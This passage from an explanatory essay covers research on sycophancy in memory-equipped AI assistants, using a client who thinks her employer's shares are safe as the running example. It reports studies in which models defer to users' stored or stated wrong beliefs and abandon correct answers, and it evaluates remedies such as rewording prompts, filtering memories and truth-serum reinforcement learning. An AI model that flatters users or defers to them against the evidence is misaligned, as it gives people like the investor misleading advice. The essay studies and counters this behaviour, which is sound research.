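| Reword the claim as a question | "Are an employer's shares a safe place for savings?" and all three notes | The notes still contain the opinion |
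| Keep only relevant notes | Her message and the two notes about shares | The filter drops the retirement date |
| Expire old notes | Her message and every note that is still true | She still holds the opinion |

None of the five keeps her opinion out completely on its own. Rewording her message would remove it from the question, and passing on only her needs would remove it from memory, so the two together would keep it out.

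### Answering before reading the notes

If the model drafted an answer before reading the notes, it might warn that a single company's shares can lose most of their value. After reading them, it could add that she has only three years to recover from a fall. An instruction could allow the model to change its conclusion because of something she needs, but not because of an opinion she holds.

Nobody seems to have tested this sequence directly, but there is indirect evidence for it. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used test questions selected so that every stored memory was accurate and relevant. Accuracy was 96.0% without the memories and 77.3% with them. With the memories, 19.4% of the previously correct answers became wrong, and all of these wrong answers followed the memory. A draft written without the memories would have preserved the correct answers.

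The percentages could come from as few as 75 questions, so they are rough. The models also got nearly all of the questions right without knowing anything about the user, so the answers can't have depended on the user's circumstances. When an answer does depend on them, a draft written without that information could be a poor starting point. For example, a model can't give a good answer to "How much of my savings should be in shares?" without knowing the user's age and plans.

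### Turning the claim into a question

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested the third remedy in the table. The researchers wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships and health, then rephrased each in ten other ways, from a plain statement to "I am convinced that…". Three models answered every version, and two models graded the answers for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and avoiding disagreement. The answers were clearly more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, which produced almost no sycophancy. "I am convinced" led to more sycophancy than "I believe", as the economic models of confident clients would predict.

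The researchers then told a model to rephrase the user's statement as a question and answer the question. This reduced sycophancy from 1.13 to 0.16 on their statistical scale, where lower is better. Telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic" reduced it only to 0.51. Sycophancy was lowest, at −0.55, when a separate model did the rephrasing and the answering model never received the original statement. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes", which leaves the opinion in place, helped less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

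This remedy takes little effort, and a user can apply it herself by asking a question instead of making a statement. But the experiment's questions had no correct answers, so it can't show whether the less sycophantic replies were more accurate. Dubois and colleagues also tested only single, model-written messages, and they warn that rewording can subtly change what a user meant. Their instruction requires a question without pronouns. In the client's case, that would turn "my employer's shares" into shares in general and omit that the savings are hers.

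Rewording also can't remove a user's opinion that is already in the assistant's memory. Removing the profile does little when the user states her view in the conversation. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models exam questions in philosophy and law along with a user's wrong answer. For eight of the models in philosophy and seven in law, adding a description of the user made no clear difference to how often the model agreed with the wrong answer.

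### Filtering the notes

Pulipaka and colleagues tested filtering memories by relevance on their benchmark. With no filter, models deferred to stored beliefs on 88% of the sycophancy questions on average. With a strict filter, which kept only notes very close in meaning to the question, the figure fell to 14%. But models then failed to use a helpful memory on 97% of the questions that needed one, up from 20% with no filter.

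Letting a separate model choose the notes was less harmful but also less effective. Failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%, and irrelevant personal details appeared less often, but sycophancy barely changed. This makes sense, because a client's opinion of her employer's shares is highly relevant to a question about those shares. A relevance filter can stop an assistant from bringing up a user's divorce when she asks for a recipe, but pandering comes from notes that are relevant to the question and still shouldn't determine the answer. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), a study of factual errors in personalized models, similarly describes errors as most likely when a question resembles the user's history but that history can't answer it.

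Retrieving fewer memories also seems unlikely to help much, since Wang and colleagues found that the number retrieved had a negligible effect compared with the user profile.

Expiry deals with notes that are no longer true. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a system that marks a note as superseded when the user's preference changes, or as retracted when she asks the assistant to stop using it. The system also assesses separately whether a note is credible and whether it is relevant to the request. A note that she likes gardening is as credible when she books a train ticket as when she plans a weekend, but it is relevant only to the weekend. Expiry is useful for notes about needs, because needs change. A note that says "Retires in three years" will be wrong in a year. But an opinion may stay current for decades, and expiry would leave that note in use.

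Telling models how to use the notes may work better than removing the notes. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several such instructions on five models. Telling models to ignore the notes unless strictly necessary reduced sycophancy but made the assistant less useful. An automated search, which revised the instructions based on where models failed, found a better balance between the two. The resulting instructions told models to sort the notes by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. However, the search used examples from the same benchmark that the instructions were tested on, so they may do less well on other questions.

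### Why needs and beliefs are hard to separate

To pass on a user's needs but not her opinions, a developer would have to decide which notes about her describe needs and which describe opinions. Ning and colleagues give the example of a user who is a cardiologist. If she asks about a new treatment guideline, the model should use technical language and skip the basics. But if she prefers treatment A and the evidence about the patient favours treatment B, her profession shouldn't change the recommendation. The note about her profession is true and isn't an opinion, but a model could still defer to it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark, models deferred to a user's claimed expertise about as often as to her stated beliefs.

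Ning and colleagues therefore keep every note and limit what it can do. Their system first generates different tasks in which a note might come up and determines what the note could properly support in each. It then writes an instruction for the task at hand and checks the answer against it. For the client, the instructions might let her retirement date affect the recommendation but let her opinion affect only what the model explains. This improved results on three benchmarks, but it adds several steps to every answer, and the same model that might pander writes the instructions.

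Xiang and colleagues' benchmark also includes cases in which a memory is valid only within certain limits. For example, a user who likes concise writing may ask for help with a team report that has to be detailed. Her preference is real, but it shouldn't apply to a report written for her team.

Memory software can also make the problem worse by leaving things out. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception to an assistant. They later asked the model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from it. On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 abandoned a right answer for the user's wrong one 6% of the time with the whole conversation and 18% to 41% of the time with the notes. On science questions, the rate rose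 only from 1% to about 3 or 4%.

The researchers attribute much of this to the systems storing short statements from the user and discarding the assistant's corrections. If the client said her shares were safe and the assistant explained why they weren't, the note might record only what she said. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the sycophancy rate for one system, Mem0, fell from 42% to 7% on the moral questions. Saving the assistant's replies too, or a summary of the conversation, substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts. A system that stores the context of an opinion can therefore be less sycophantic than one that stores only the opinion.

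Storing a user's opinions can also be more useful than storing nothing. When the user was right and the model was initially wrong, the notes led the model to the right answer on 72 to 87% of moral questions and 38 to 43% of science questions. A system that hid all opinions would lose those corrections. But the model can't easily distinguish correct opinions from incorrect ones, since the notes moved it strongly toward both right and wrong answers.

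### A reward that needs no correct answers

These remedies remove what the model would agree with, but they don't make it less willing to agree. A developer could instead train it to stick to its answers, but raters often can't tell which answer is right. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, try to avoid this problem by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys with no answer key.

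Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Respondents earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who privately thinks the shares are risky therefore expects "risky" to be a more common answer than the group predicts, so she expects to earn the most by answering honestly.

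Mytsyk and colleagues replace the people with 64 answers from a single model to the same true-or-false question, asked after a user has stated an opinion. Each answer comes with a prediction, and its reward is

log(share who gave this answer / share the group predicted) + score for the accuracy of its own prediction.

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the individual predictions. Suppose the user says a stock is safe, and the model's 64 answers split evenly between "safe" and "risky", although each came with a prediction that 70% would be "safe". "Risky" is more common than predicted, at 50% against 30%, so its first term is 0.51, while "safe" is less common than predicted and gets −0.34. The second term is −0.09 for every answer, so the totals are 0.42 for "risky" and −0.42 for "safe", and training makes the model more likely to say "risky".

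If every answer had predicted that only 30% would agree with the user, the signs would reverse and training would reward agreement. The method therefore works only if the model learns to predict how often it panders, which the second term is meant to train it to do.

### What the method assumes and where it fails

The proofs treat the 64 answers as separate respondents who share the same general expectations, each with some private evidence and trying to earn as much as possible. They also assume that each answer carries information about the others, and that the model can only report its own view or repeat the user's. Under these assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one. They don't prove that training will make the model less sycophantic.

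It did in their main test. They trained SmolLM3, a small 3-billion-parameter model, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. A user's opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. The table compares this with training on other rewards.

| Reward used in training | Change in answers that flipped, in points | Change in accuracy under the user's opinion, in points |
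|---|---|---|
| Both terms | −19 | +13 |
| First term only (surprisingly common answers) | +24 | −29 |
| Second term only (accurate predictions) | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers, which the other rewards don't use | −18 | +17 |

The second row shows the failure that the theory predicts. Without a reward for accurate predictions, the model drifted toward a single answer. With the instructions used in training, its flip rate improved by 24 points, because a model that always gives the same answer never flips. Only the fall in accuracy revealed the problem.

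The third row is harder to explain. The second term doesn't depend on whether an answer agrees with the user, yet rewarding it alone worked nearly as well as the full method. The researchers suggest that telling the model it would earn more for surprisingly common answers may have been enough to discourage agreement. If so, the scoring rule explains less of the effect. The researchers ran each version only once.

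Other results were weaker. Of five small models, three showed little change on the true-or-false questions, though one of them, Qwen3, was less sycophantic to begin with. By the end of training, a fourth, Phi-3, gave the same answer to every question, so the researchers used the correct answers to choose an earlier version, even though the method is supposed to work without them. If a model agrees with the user in all 64 answers and predicts that it will, every reward is zero and it learns nothing, so the method can't correct a model that always panders on a question.

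The truth serum also rewards the model's beliefs, whether or not they are true. A model that wrongly rated the shares as safe would learn to give that answer with less regard for the user's opinion, much like the Canadian advisers who sincerely recommended expensive funds. A simpler method, which trains the model on correct answers paired with random user opinions, cut flips to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation. That method needs correct answers, so the truth serum makes most sense where nobody has them. But many of those questions call for judgment, and the experiments covered only true-or-false answers and choices between two options, which can't reveal softened advice.

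### Offering a second adviser

A client who can't trust her adviser could ask another who gains nothing from her decision. Utpal Bhattacharya, Andreas Hackethal and colleagues studied this option in their 2012 paper *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* One of Germany's largest brokerages offered free, unbiased advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. About 5% accepted. The customers who most needed the advice were the least likely to accept it, and those who did accept hardly followed it, so their portfolios improved little.

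Good advice changed sceptics' minds in the Boston video experiment, but the researchers showed it to them. The German customers had to ask for the advice and then trade their own holdings.

An optional honesty setting in an AI assistant would probably face the first of these obstacles. If an assistant inappropriately agrees with users 20% of the time, and 5% of users switch on a setting that halves that rate, the average falls only to 19.5%. The benefit could be even smaller if the people who choose the setting already discount the assistant's agreement. Users who trust the assistant completely would gain the most, but they have no reason to look for the setting. Temporary chats also depend on users choosing to use them.

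The comparison with Germany isn't exact, because changing a setting takes a few seconds and affects every later answer, whereas the brokerage's customers had to act on each recommendation. A developer could also avoid the problem by switching the setting on for everyone and letting people turn it off. Some users would turn it off, since users in several experiments rated candid assistants lower than ordinary ones. A trial that turned the setting on for a random half of users would show how many kept it on and whether the assistant corrected mistaken users more often.
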